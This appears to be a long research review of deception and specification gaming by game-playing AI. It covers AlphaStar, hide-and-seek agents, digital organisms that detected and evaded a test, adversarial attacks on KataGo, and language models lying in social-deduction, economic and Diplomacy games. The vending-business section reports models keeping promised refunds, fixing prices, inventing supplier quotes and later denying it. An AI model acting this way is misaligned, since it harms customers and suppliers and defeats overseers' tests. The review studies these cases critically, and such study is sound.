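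Their source for the feints is a Vox article by Kelsey Piper, *StarCraft is a deep, complicated war strategy game* (2019), published that January when DeepMind revealed the December matches. The 99.8% figure is for the version that played online later that year, with a camera, tighter limits on its actions, and new training for all three races. So even if the December version did feint, that would not show that feints helped the later one reach its rank. "Defeat 99.8%" is also inaccurate, because AlphaStar was rated above 99.8% of players but faced very few of them.

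Neither the paper by Vinyals and colleagues nor DeepMind's two posts mention feints. That is only weak evidence against the claim, since they describe few individual tactics of any kind. The closest example is the sacrifice of the Oracles, but its stated purpose was to disrupt the opponent's workers and economy. Such an attack would be a feint only if it also drew defenders away from a more important attack.

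#### How to recognise a feint

Suppose a replay shows one of AlphaStar's armies approaching a base and turning back while another attacks elsewhere. The first army may have been a decoy. Or AlphaStar may have planned a real attack, seen too many defenders and given up. It may also have copied the movement from the human replays, in which players presumably feint, without learning its purpose.

Timing would help distinguish these explanations. A decoy is more likely if the second army set out before the defenders moved, and if the first turned back without meeting new resistance. One example would prove little, because a game contains thousands of actions and some will look coordinated by chance. Researchers would need to find the pattern in many games, and they could look for it in the replays DeepMind published of its demonstration matches and all of AlphaStar's online games.

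Researchers could get stronger evidence by restarting one of the agent's games many times from the moment before the first army set out, and hiding that army from the opponent in half of the runs. If the main attack succeeded more often when the opponent could see the supposed decoy, the decoy worked by changing what the opponent did. *Deceptive actions in combat sports* describes research that uses a similar measure, comparing how well opponents anticipate an action before and after a fake.

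This would show that the movement misled opponents, but not why AlphaStar made it. Researchers could investigate the reason by continuing to train the agent against opponents that never react to decoys, without the penalty for unhuman play. If the decoys disappeared, AlphaStar had probably kept using them because earlier opponents reacted to them. That result would come close to meeting the intent-based definition of deception, which depends on whether an agent would act differently if the other player's response were fixed. Park and colleagues describe no such test.

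It is still plausible that AlphaStar learned to feint, because the game hides information, human players provided examples, and a decoy that fooled other members of the league would help the agent win. But the published evidence does not show that AlphaStar feinted.

### Surprise without deception

Fog of war also lets a player hide an attack without faking another. *Improving the Scalability of the Magnitude-Based Deceptive Path-Planning Using Subgoal Graphs* distinguishes denial, which hides key information, from deception in a narrower sense, which presents misleading information. Moving an army unseen is denial, while sending a decoy army is deception. A replay that shows AlphaStar surprising an opponent could be an example of either.

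Move 37 was not deceptive, because it hid nothing and its strength did not depend on Lee misjudging it. A feint fails if the opponent understands it, because the defenders stay where they are and the attacker has sent an army across the map for nothing.

*A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* nevertheless cites AlphaGo as a system that learned ruses by trial and error, and contrasts such systems with agents that deliberately target other agents' inferences. In Go, a ruse can only be a move that invites a mistake, which is too broad a test for deception. Lee's move 78 succeeded because AlphaGo replied badly, but Lee had not misrepresented anything, since AlphaGo could see the whole position and misjudged it.

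## Can developers foresee what a self-trained agent will do?

Developers know what their training rewards, but they usually can't predict which strategies it will produce. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of 32 anecdotes about evolved programs that surprised their makers, points out that for many programs nobody can predict the result without running them.

Self-trained agents surprise their developers in three ways:

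- They play better within the rules than anyone expected, as AlphaGo did with move 37.
- They exploit a flaw in the rules or in the simulator.
- They fail badly against an opponent unlike any they met in training.

Brilliant moves, exploits of software bugs, and uncorrected mistakes can all come from the same training loop. Self-play reinforces whatever wins against the current opponents in the game as the programmers coded it. It rewards a brilliant move and a bug exploit equally if they win equally often. The agent gets almost no training on positions that it and its copies never reach, so mistakes there don't reduce its reward and can persist indefinitely.

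### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) described an experiment at OpenAI that produced surprises of the first two sorts. One to three hiders played against one to three seekers in a simulated arena with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. At each moment the hiders scored 1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, while the seekers scored the opposite. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare. Agents received no direct reward for using the boxes or ramps.

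| Games played so far | New strategy |
|---|---|
| None | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 25 million | Hiders build shelters out of boxes and lock them |
| 100 million | Seekers use ramps to jump into the shelters |
| 110 million | Hiders first drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there |
| 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
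| Later | Hiders lock every box they can before building |

According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI's team had predicted the chasing and the shelters, and expected locking the ramps to be the last stage. "Box surfing" appeared about 270 million games later. Agents could do it because they could push themselves in any direction even when off the ground, and a box they were holding moved with them. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not known its environment supported some of the strategies.

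The shelters and the locked ramps were good play within the rules. Box surfing exploited a flaw in the simulator. So did other behaviour that Baker and colleagues considered unwanted, such as hiders leaving the arena while shielding themselves with boxes. Leaving the arena is a clear case of specification gaming, because it keeps the hiders out of sight but defeats the purpose of the game. Box surfing is a weaker case, because the seekers still had to find the hiders.

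None of this deceived anyone. A seeker on a box can get over the wall even if the hiders know the trick, unless they lock the boxes in time. The developers were mistaken about what their simulator allowed, but the agents did not cause that mistake.

Small changes to the arena altered what the agents learned. With one agent on each side and no walls, only two stages appeared, and the hiders ran away or carried boxes as shields. With larger teams and no walls, four stages appeared. The objective was the same each time, so the developers could not have predicted the strategies from the objective alone.

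Developers can fail to predict what agents will do even when they design a game to encourage a particular strategy. In one variant, seekers collected food and hiders tried to protect it. Baker and colleagues expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner while the seekers were unable to move, and boxed them in. This strategy completely surprised the researchers, though it broke no rule and required no bug.

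### Bugs that win games

A flaw can remain hidden even in a game that people have played for decades. Researchers at the University of Freiburg evolved an agent to play the Atari game Q\*bert, and it found a sequence of moves after which the game kept awarding points instead of advancing to the next level. This raised the best score by such a program from about 24,000 to nearly a million. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* reports that even the original developers, who had worked on a different version of the game, did not know about the bug.

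Another anecdote in the collection comes from a 1997 programming contest at the University of Texas at Austin, where students' programs played five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an infinite board. One program evolved to begin with a move extremely far away. Its opponents expanded their internal copy of the board to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed, so they forfeited the game.

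Neither agent deceived anyone. The distant move won because the opposing programs could not store the board and crashed. They would have crashed no matter how they had evaluated the position.

### The organisms that played dead

In a third case from the same collection, the behaviour did produce a false result. Digital organisms are small programs that copy themselves with random errors and compete for computing resources. Some perform tasks that make their code run faster, and so multiply faster. The researcher Charles Ofria wanted to study how organisms cope with harmful mutations, while preventing faster copiers from taking over. His system paused after each mutation, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

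Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that he had been using the same inputs in every test. The organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then multiplied quickly in the main environment.

This fits Park and colleagues' definition of deception, because the test systematically gave Ofria a false result, which let the organisms multiply. It resembles the biologists' example of the harmless fly with a wasp's stripes. It does not meet the intent-based definition, because an organism with the mutation would stop copying on those inputs even if the test could not delete it. The test influenced this behavior only through natural selection, which preserved the organisms that stopped.

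Ofria then varied the test inputs to match those in the main environment. The organisms could no longer recognise the test, but copying speeds still rose. Some organisms performed the speed-boosting tasks only part of the time. One that did so half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and afterwards it could copy itself faster than its parent.

This second behaviour is harder to call deceptive, because the test showed a fair sample of what the organism did. The problem was that a single trial was too little evidence. Ten independent trials would catch all but about one in 1,000 organisms that performed the tasks half the time, but would miss 35% of those that performed them a tenth of the time. Ofria eventually solved the problem by monitoring copying speeds in the main environment and removing any organism that outpaced its ancestors.

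These organisms evolved by mutation and selection, not self-play, but developers create a similar pressure whenever they repeatedly test versions of an agent and keep the ones that pass.

Evolved agents have also misled each other. In an experiment with small robots that could flash a blue light, some robots came to treat blue as a sign of food. Competing robots then evolved to flash blue next to poison. This is a clearer case of deception than the organisms' behaviour, since the signal worked by drawing rivals to the poison.

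### Beating a superhuman Go program

KataGo is a freely available Go program that learned by self-play and is far stronger than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs for the sole purpose of beating it. Their method differs from self-play in four ways:

1. The attacker plays against a fixed copy of KataGo, which does not learn from the games.
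2. It learns only from its own moves, because it is trying to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.
3. When it searches ahead, it uses KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. It can give the network any position and see the output, but it can't see the network's internal weights.
4. It starts from random play against an early, weak version of KataGo. When it wins often enough, it moves on to later versions and then to versions that search further ahead.

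The first attacker beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Training the attacker took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. The attacker claimed one corner and scattered stones elsewhere. KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% and passed. The attacker then passed too, which ended the game. Under the scoring rules KataGo was using, the empty points around the attacker's scattered stones counted for neither side, so KataGo lost. Human players would normally agree that such stones were lost and remove them.

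This attack depended on a technicality, and a simple rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early defeated it completely. Wang and colleagues then trained a new attacker against the patched program, and this attacker found a much more serious weakness.

#### The ring

In Go, a player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The second attacker begins by placing a small group that looks lost. KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a ring. The attacker then gradually surrounds the ring from outside and captures it, which usually decides the game.

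In one game that an expert analysed, KataGo could still have saved its ring just before move 189. The expert thought that even a player with only a few months' experience might have found the saving move. In such games, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

| KataGo's search, in simulations per move | Attacker's wins |
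|---|---|
| None | 100% of 1,048 games |
| 4,096 | 97.3% of 1,000 games |
| 1 million | 82% of 50 games |
| 10 million | 72% of 50 games |

The first row is for the patched version of KataGo and the others are for the original. At 4,096 simulations, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Ten million simulations would take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, so searching further is not a practical defence. In five positions from lost games, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion simulations.

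The attacker is a poor Go player. A novice on the team beat it, and it ranked at about beginner level on a public server. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied its games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo program on the server, and also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Other people have since used the attack against KataGo and four other strong programs. The attack takes some skill, because the attacker must also hold enough of the rest of the board, but defending against it does not.

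#### Why does KataGo misjudge the ring?

David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that Go programs have trouble judging groups that loop around and connect to themselves, which are rare in normal games. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one without. The activity was similar up to layer 25 and then diverged sharply in a few parts of layer 26. Later training on ring positions changed the same parts. These findings help locate the problem but do not fully explain it.

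Wu also suspected the type of network. KataGo's convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, so it might have learned a local test of a group's safety that fails on large rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, checked this by training a strong Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. After further training, the attacker beat it in 78% of games, so convolution isn't the cause.

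Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining explanation for KataGo's weakness, though they can't rule out a more general weakness of deep learning. Idealised self-play would reach a Nash equilibrium and leave no such weakness, but Go has about 10^172 possible positions, and real training reaches very few of them. KataGo doesn't learn to defend a ring of stones if the copy it trains against never tries to capture one.

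#### Was KataGo deceived?

The attack on the ring works only if the opponent misjudges the position, unlike AlphaGo's move 37. The attacker also chose its moves by predicting KataGo's replies, and KataGo acted on a badly mistaken estimate. Both definitions could therefore apply.

However, the attack is better described as exploiting a blind spot, because every stone was visible and the program misjudged the position, as with Lee Sedol's move 78 against AlphaGo.

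### Attempts to fix KataGo

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its training games from ring positions. This soon stopped the original attacker from winning. Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, and it began to win again with a slightly different ring.

Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and tried two defences of their own. One was the vision transformer, and the other alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. *Beyond the Board* (2024), an account of the project, compares this to the arms race in cybersecurity.

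| Defence | Defender's simulations per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same with newer attacks added, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped, but none made KataGo as reliable as a person in these positions. After nine rounds, KataGo usually beat all the attackers it had trained against. A new attacker won 81% of games against this version when KataGo used 512 simulations per move, but only 4% when KataGo used 4,096. To a human player, the rings that beat each version looked like minor variations on the same idea.

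One attack on the December 2023 version of KataGo led it to give away two stones for no benefit, in a position where the rule against repeating earlier positions stopped it from recapturing. The attack won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 simulations, but worked less well against deeper search. Training on rings could not have prepared KataGo for this attack, because it did not use a ring.

The peer-reviewed version of the study, by Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), also found that no defence withstood attackers that could adapt to it. Tseng and colleagues still think a full defence may be possible, because training KataGo against a known attack takes relatively little computation. In their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method called MADRID that could make finding attacks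 less computationally demanding, since it doesn't need to train an attacker to search for situations in which an agent fails.

Developers could also change how the agent learns. Both teams suggest training it with counterfactual regret minimisation or with DeepNash's method, or training it against a varied population of opponents, as DeepMind did with AlphaStar's exploiters. Neither team tested whether any of these methods would protect a Go program.

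### What testing can and can't show

Suppose an agent plays 10,000 independent test games without a serious failure. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)^10,000, which falls below 5% once *p* exceeds about 0.03%. The developers can therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 0.03%, but only against opponents like those in the test. KataGo very rarely failed against ordinary opponents, but it failed in 97% of games against an opponent trained to beat it. Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, no one had exploited these weaknesses.

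Training an attacker is a much better way to find such failures, because it looks for positions that ordinary games rarely reach. Although a successful attack proves that a weakness exists, an attacker may fail only because it was not good enough. In the nine rounds of training, the attackers in rounds five, six and eight did poorly, which made KataGo look more secure, but the final attacker beat the KataGo versions from all three rounds. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck during training.

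### Does it matter if every move is legal?

One could still argue that game-playing agents are predictable enough. KataGo can only place a stone, pass or resign. Its developers can't foresee every mistake, but they know the worst result is a lost game. Tseng and colleagues similarly point out that it should be easy to build a reliable agent for Go, partly because an attacker has few valid moves each turn.

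This is a good argument about KataGo, but a list of legal actions limits only what an agent can do directly. The hide-and-seek developers had programmed every action themselves but didn't know that agents could combine moving and grabbing to ride a box. In the noughts-and-crosses contest, the distant move was legal on an infinite board, but it also crashed the opponent's program.

How reassuring the list of permitted actions is therefore depends on what those actions can affect. A Go program's moves normally affect only the board. Wang and colleagues warn that similar failures could have dire consequences in automated trading or self-driving cars, where a permitted action, such as placing an order or braking, can do serious harm.

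## How do general language models behave in games that reward lying?

The same language model may play a werewolf in one conversation and answer customers' questions in another. If it lies in the game, people who rely on it elsewhere have reason to ask why.

Pluribus started from random play, whereas a language model starts its first game after training on a huge amount of human writing, including stories of bluffs and betrayals. Its developers have usually also trained it to be helpful and honest. When it lies in that game, the lie comes from some mixture of this training and the instructions in its prompt.

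Researchers can ask a language model to write a private plan before it messages the other players, then compare the plan with the messages. The comparison is useful but imperfect evidence, because the plan is also generated text and may not describe what produced the model's choice.

How much we can learn about a model from a lie depends on whether the task called for lying. Some roles require it, some games only allow it, and models sometimes lie without being asked to.

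### Roles that require lying

In Werewolf, Mafia and Among Us, a small hidden group kills the other players one by one, while those players try to identify the killers and vote them out. Because a werewolf who answers every question honestly loses, a good lie in these games is evidence that a model can lie well, but little evidence of whether it would lie when it had a choice.

In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games of a text version of Among Us with four to eight players, all of them copies of Meta's Llama 3.2. The killers, called impostors, won most of the games. They rarely told outright lies and mostly deceived by equivocating, which means making vague or hedged statements that are hard to disprove. They equivocated more when other players put pressure on them, but this had no reliable link to winning.

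Milkowski and Weninger think the vagueness reflects a conflict between training for factual accuracy and training to complete the task. That is plausible, but a weak model might also be vague because it has lost track of the game. The study tested only one model, so it's hard to tell which explanation is right.

Winning is a poor measure of lying in any case, because it also depends on the other players. Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, separated these contributions with a small version of Mafia. Three players talk: a mafioso, a detective who knows who the mafioso is, and a villager who knows nothing and has to decide which of them to believe. Ten models played 14,000 games, and a simple formula predicted the results fairly well:

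ln(p / (1 − p)) = v × (m − d)

Here p is the mafioso's chance of winning, m is its skill at deceiving, d is the detective's skill at getting the truth across, and v is how strongly the villager responds to the difference between the two skills. If d is one point higher than m, the mafioso wins 50% of games when v is 0, 27% when v is 1 and 12% when v is 2.

Models varied widely in how well they voted as the villager. Grok 3 Mini voted correctly in 85.7% of games, while Claude Sonnet 4, a bigger and more expensive model, did so in 50.6%, about the same as chance. Some models also made the mafioso's job easier by withholding information as the detective. Llama 3.1 8B never revealed its role in 69.9% of games, whereas GPT-5 Mini revealed what it knew in the first round of talk in 99.8%.

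Asking models to report their own lies doesn't work well either. Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025), in *WOLF*, had the players in 100 games of Werewolf label each of their own statements as honest or deceptive. The werewolves labelled 56 of 74 statements as deceptive, but ordinary villagers, who had no secret role to protect, did the same for 107 of 150. (The paper's abstract gives a much larger total number of statements than its results section, so its counts need some caution.)

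#### Blood on the Clocktower

The most recent models are much better at these games. Dwarkesh Patel's *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (2026) reports on 386 matches of Blood on the Clocktower, a game like Werewolf but more complicated. The evil team includes a Demon, who kills a player each night, and the good team wins by executing the Demon. In each match, copies of one model formed the good team and copies of another formed the evil team.

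In one match, GPT-6 Astra played the evil team. Its Demon claimed to be the Investigator, a good character who learns who might be evil. A teammate, whose power would keep helping the evil side after his death, privately suggested that the Demon accuse him. The good players executed the teammate, and one of them used his own power to confirm that the dead player had been evil. The Demon became the most trusted player, and evil won.

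The plan's central accusation was true, so a detector that checked each accusation against the facts would have marked it as honest, even though it was meant to make the Demon's false claim believable.

In another match, Claude Opus 5.5 played an evil character who would become the new Demon if the current one died. The model voted to execute its own team's Demon and proposed executing the Saint next if the game continued. Executing the Saint would lose the game for the good team. The Saint, convinced that the game was about to end, called this a fair deal.

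Patel ranked the models by Elo, a rating in which the gap between two players predicts how often each wins. Astra, released in September 2026, was about 430 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, which implies that Astra would win about 92% of games between them. The gap doesn't reflect only skill at lying, since the game also rewards catching liars and coordinating with teammates.

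### Promises that nobody enforces

Lying is more informative when a player could also do well by telling the truth. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, tested this with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Groups of five players took part in six standard games from economics, for ten rounds each. Every round had three stages:

1. Each player privately wrote down the action it intended to take, what it would announce, and how it would respond to the others.
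2. The players announced their actions in turn, each seeing the announcements made before its own.
3. After reading all the announcements, each player privately chose its real action.

The players then saw what everyone had done and rated each other's trustworthiness from 1 to 5. These ratings went into the next round's planning prompt.

An announcement counted as broken if the player's action differed from it. The break counted as premeditated if the player's private plan already differed from the announcement, and as impulsive if the player announced its plan honestly and then did something else.

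The table shows how often players broke their announcements when all five were copies of the same model. The figure in brackets is the share of those breaks that were premeditated, calculated from the detailed results.

| Game | Conflict | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | A shared bill rewards expensive orders | 97% (100%) | 27% (98%) | 98% (100%) |
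| El Farol Bar | Going out pays only if fewer than half go | 49% (32%) | 37% (74%) | 99% (100%) |
| Tragedy of the Commons | Too large a total catch empties the lake | 74% (54%) | 54% (89%) | 10% (28%) |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | All lose unless somebody volunteers | 29% (4%) | 62% (44%) | 66% (87%) |
| Public Goods | Players gain from others' contributions | 26% (92%) | 20% (92%) | 88% (95%) |
| Weakest Link | The lowest effort limits everyone's reward | 15% (76%) | 0% | 25% (75%) |

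In the four cases where players broke their word most often, at least 95% of the breaks were already in the private plan. For GPT-5.2 in El Farol, however, Shi and colleagues report a share of about a third in their detailed results but above 96% in their introduction.

#### What the broken announcements achieved

The Diner's Dilemma shows why these rates need interpretation. Five diners split a bill equally, and each can order an expensive dish, which costs $8 and is worth $10 to them, or a cheap one, which costs $2 and is worth $5. Switching to the expensive dish gives a diner $5 more enjoyment and adds only $1.20 to their share of the bill, so everyone is tempted to switch. But if all five do, each has a net gain of $2 instead of the $3 they would have had if everyone had ordered the cheap dish.

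GPT-5.2 players all announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, so each earned exactly $2, the same as if they had announced their orders honestly. Their average trust rating was 1.2, where 1 means that the other player will definitely defect or lie. The false announcements were attempts at deception, but they can have fooled almost nobody after the first round.

Llama players did the opposite, announcing the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one, and earned an average of $2.99. Their announcements were false about as often as GPT-5.2's, but they chose more generously than they had announced.

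Claude players all broke their announcements in the first round, but only 6% did so in the second, and the rate then stayed between 12% and 28%. Their earnings remained at about $2. They mostly stopped lying about ordering the expensive dish but kept ordering it. In the Public Goods game, GPT-5.2 and Claude both broke nearly every announcement at first, but by the end they broke only 5% and 8%, respectively.

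Lying earned more in mixed groups. One Llama player among four Claude players earned an average of $0.02 in the Diner's Dilemma, compared with $2.62 for each Claude player. Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treated the others' announcements as commitments, while Claude and GPT-5.2 treated them as cheap talk, meaning non-binding statements that don't directly affect payoffs. This explanation doesn't obviously fit a result in their appendix, where two Llama players among three GPT-5.2 players earned $2.85 more than the GPT-5.2 players did.

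#### How much did the prompt suggest?

Every player's prompts included an instruction to maximise its own outcome. The planning prompt had separate questions about what the player would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ. The final prompt included a reminder of the player's private plan, which made the plan easier to follow. The word "premeditated" may therefore make the behaviour sound more sinister than it was.

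The same prompts, which permitted lying, led to very different behavior in different games. Claude never broke an announcement in Weakest Link, where everyone gets the highest payoff by honestly coordinating on high effort, but it broke 62% of its announcements in the Volunteer's Dilemma.

Most of Cicero's broken promises came from later changes of plan. In the Diner's Dilemma, the language models wrote down one plan and then announced a different one.

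### Broken promises in Diplomacy

In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had general-purpose models play full Diplomacy, including negotiation, without any training for the game. The model under test always played France. In the main benchmark, six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, played the other powers.

The researchers tracked promises for four models in eight games each. GPT-4o identified France's promises and then judged whether its next orders kept them. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the fewest, 35.2%, and Kimi K2 the most, 51.2%. The rates varied greatly with the kind of promise:

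| Model | Not to attack | To stay neutral | To join an attack | To support a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19% | 10% | 60% | 66% |
| Mistral-Small | 29% | 23% | 78% | 76% |
| Qwen3 | 34% | 25% | 62% | 74% |
| Kimi K2 | 49% | 30% | 62% | 72% |

Duffy and colleagues read this pattern as a sign that the models understood the strategic downside of keeping a promise, since they kept the promises that restricted them least. But incompetence would produce much the same pattern. A player can stay neutral by doing nothing, but supporting another unit requires a correctly written order for the right unit at the right time. The judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise, and the game rejected 6% to 14% of the models' orders in the benchmark. With a basic prompt, Mistral-Small ordered its units to stay put 59% of the time, which would keep most promises of neutrality but break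 most promises of support.

Kimi K2's record on non-aggression is harder to excuse because an attack normally requires a deliberate order. According to GPT-4o, which served as the judge, Kimi K2 broke nearly half of its promises not to attack. But GPT-4o's judgments were not very reliable. They agreed only moderately with each other when the researchers ran it several times on 50 messages with different settings.

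These rates are not directly comparable with the figure of under 1% that Wongkamjan and colleagues found for Cicero. The Cicero figure is a share of all messages, many of which promised nothing, while Duffy and colleagues counted only promises. The two studies also used different detectors and different opponents. A fair comparison would apply one detector to both kinds of player in the same games, which neither study did.

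### A vending business with no instruction to lie

Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, tests models by having them run a simulated vending-machine business. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the model manages stock, prices, suppliers and refunds for a simulated year, and its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. In a competitive version called the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email each other.

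Nobody tells the models to lie. The role of shopkeeper doesn't require deceiving customers, and an honest shopkeeper can make a profit. But the score counts only money, so paying a refund lowers it.

TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business better than its rivals and bending every rule to win* reports that in the first of the 2026 tests, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed to refund a customer for an expired chocolate bar and then kept the money, reasoning that "every dollar matters". It finished the year with $8,017, compared with $5,478 for Gemini 3 and $3,591 for GPT-5.2. Futurism reports that in the Arena, Claude fixed the price of bottled water with its competitors, sent them to expensive suppliers, and months later denied having done so.

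Later Claude models varied in how much they lied and fixed prices. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found fewer price cartels than with earlier models and no instances of deception. Two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that the old tactics had returned. Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price, and it was the only one of three models in the Arena to start a price-fixing scheme.

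Claude Opus 5 followed in July. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, the model invented competitors' quotes when bargaining with suppliers and broke 11 price truces, compared with two by OpenAI's model and one by Kimi. It once recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later proposed similar schemes.

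Only some of these behaviours are deception. Competitors who fix a price and stick to it harm their customers but keep their word to each other. A broken truce is a broken commitment, but the agreement may have been sincere when the model made it. The count of 11 also depends on how many truces each model made. The invented quotes are the clearest lies, because their only apparent purpose was to get a supplier to lower its price. Withholding refunds is closer to specification gaming, because it raises the score but defeats the purpose of running a decent business.

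It isn't clear that lying helped the models win. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) says Opus 5 finished the July competition with the highest average balance, $11,182. TechFeed attributes that figure to Opus 5's solo runs and puts GPT-5.6 Sol first in the Arena, with about $7,400 to Opus 5's $7,000. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) relays an earlier claim that GPT-5.5 won with clean tactics, but the claim came from Sam Altman, who runs the company that makes GPT-5.5.

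Opus 4.8 was more honest than its predecessors and earned less. At least part of the drop may have had a cause other than its honesty, because the model also did worse on Blueprint-Bench 2, a separate benchmark.

The evidence comes from a small number of runs, and much of it consists of examples that Andon Labs chose to publish. It shows that several models lied to make money without being told to, but not how often they do so.

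### Are they good players?

None of these studies shows that a language model is superhuman at deception. All the matches were between models, so a high rating means only that a model beats other models. Patel's results show rapid improvement during 2026, but Astra could be far ahead of Opus 4.6 and still lose to experienced human players, or it could beat them easily.

These studies also did not match a general language model against the specialised programs Cicero, at Diplomacy, or Pluribus, at poker. The models of 2025 were probably weaker than Cicero at choosing moves, because they often submitted invalid orders even though their prompts listed the legal ones. Newer models may make far fewer such mistakes.

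Instructions also strongly affect how a model plays a game it has not trained for. Duffy and colleagues raised Devstral-Small's win rate as France from three games in ten to nine in ten by rewriting the prompt to encourage attacks.

### Is the model only playing a part?

These lies may belong to the character rather than the model. A model playing a werewolf writes what a werewolf would say, as an actor speaks a character's lines. In *Tells of a Lying Machine*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) call the talk in Werewolf "role-prescribed strategic communication" and cite Murray Shanahan and others, who in 2023 put forward a view of language models as role-players.

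In one of their experiments, six models wrote speeches for the same moments in 200 Werewolf discussions, once as an ordinary villager and once as a wolf told to speak like a villager. The models used more words expressing certainty as wolves, although their weights and the public discussion were the same. This shows that the prompt affected their language, but the role and the instruction changed together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. It also does not show that any model lied, because it did not check whether the statements were true.

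For games that require lying, the objection is convincing. A model that plays the Demon well in Blood on the Clocktower has done what the user wanted, and refusing to lie would spoil the game. The objection is also somewhat convincing for the Diner's Dilemma, where the model is told it is playing a "strategic game" and asked for the best outcome. It could reasonably take this as an invitation to play a ruthless competitor.

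This argument is weaker for the vending business, where the model plays a shopkeeper, because most shopkeepers don't invent quotes or withhold refunds they have promised. A defender could answer that the model recognised it was in a simulation and chose to play a dishonest shopkeeper. But the model could do the same in a real shop if the instructions looked similar, and a real supplier would lose money whether or not the model was playing a character when it lied.

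The role also can't explain all of the differences between models. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 both ran vending machines for Andon Labs, but in the published accounts only one of them lied to a supplier. This difference presumably comes from their training.

A model's honesty can vary from game to game. Claude Opus 4.6 was perfectly honest in Weakest Link but broke most of its announcements in the Volunteer's Dilemma. TechFeed notes that Anthropic had described Opus 5 as having the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models only days before reports of its broken truces appeared. Both findings could be accurate if the model is honest in most conversations but less so when money is the only measure of success. An average over ordinary conversations could easily fail to show this difference.

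Researchers could test the role-play explanation by having a model run the same business twice, once described as a simulation and once as a real shop. They could also explicitly instruct it to be honest. If the model stopped giving false quotes when told the shop was real, that would support the role-play explanation. If it kept giving them, especially after the instruction to be honest, it would be hard to argue that it was only playing a role.

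## Does deception learned in a game carry over to other tasks?

Deception learned in a game could turn up elsewhere in three ways:

- People use the trained model for another task, and it misleads them there too.
- Developers apply the same training method to another task that rewards misleading people, and a new model learns to do so.
- People copy a technique that worked in a game, such as a way of gaining another player's trust, and use it for fraud.

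Pluribus can't bluff outside poker, because its only inputs are cards and bets. Developers could use its algorithm to train a program to bid in auctions, but that program would have to learn any bluffing from the auctions themselves.

A general-purpose language model accepts any text, so people can use it for other tasks without changing it. Cicero is an intermediate case because its language model could reply to almost any English message, as the girlfriend exchange showed, but its planner works only with Diplomacy orders.

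*Multi-agent KTO* (2025) describes a language model trained to play Werewolf. The paper calls bluffing in such games fundamentally different from real-world deception and says the bluffing should stay confined to games, but whether it does has to be tested.

### Copying the technique

Starace and colleagues argue that techniques for deceiving players transfer easily to serious crimes. In the literature they reviewed, game programs and higher-stakes systems shared training methods, objectives and patterns of interaction. For example, a chatbot that builds rapport with players to influence their choices works much like one that builds rapport with a victim to steal an identity. The review does not trace any fraud back to a game program, so this is evidence only that the techniques are similar.

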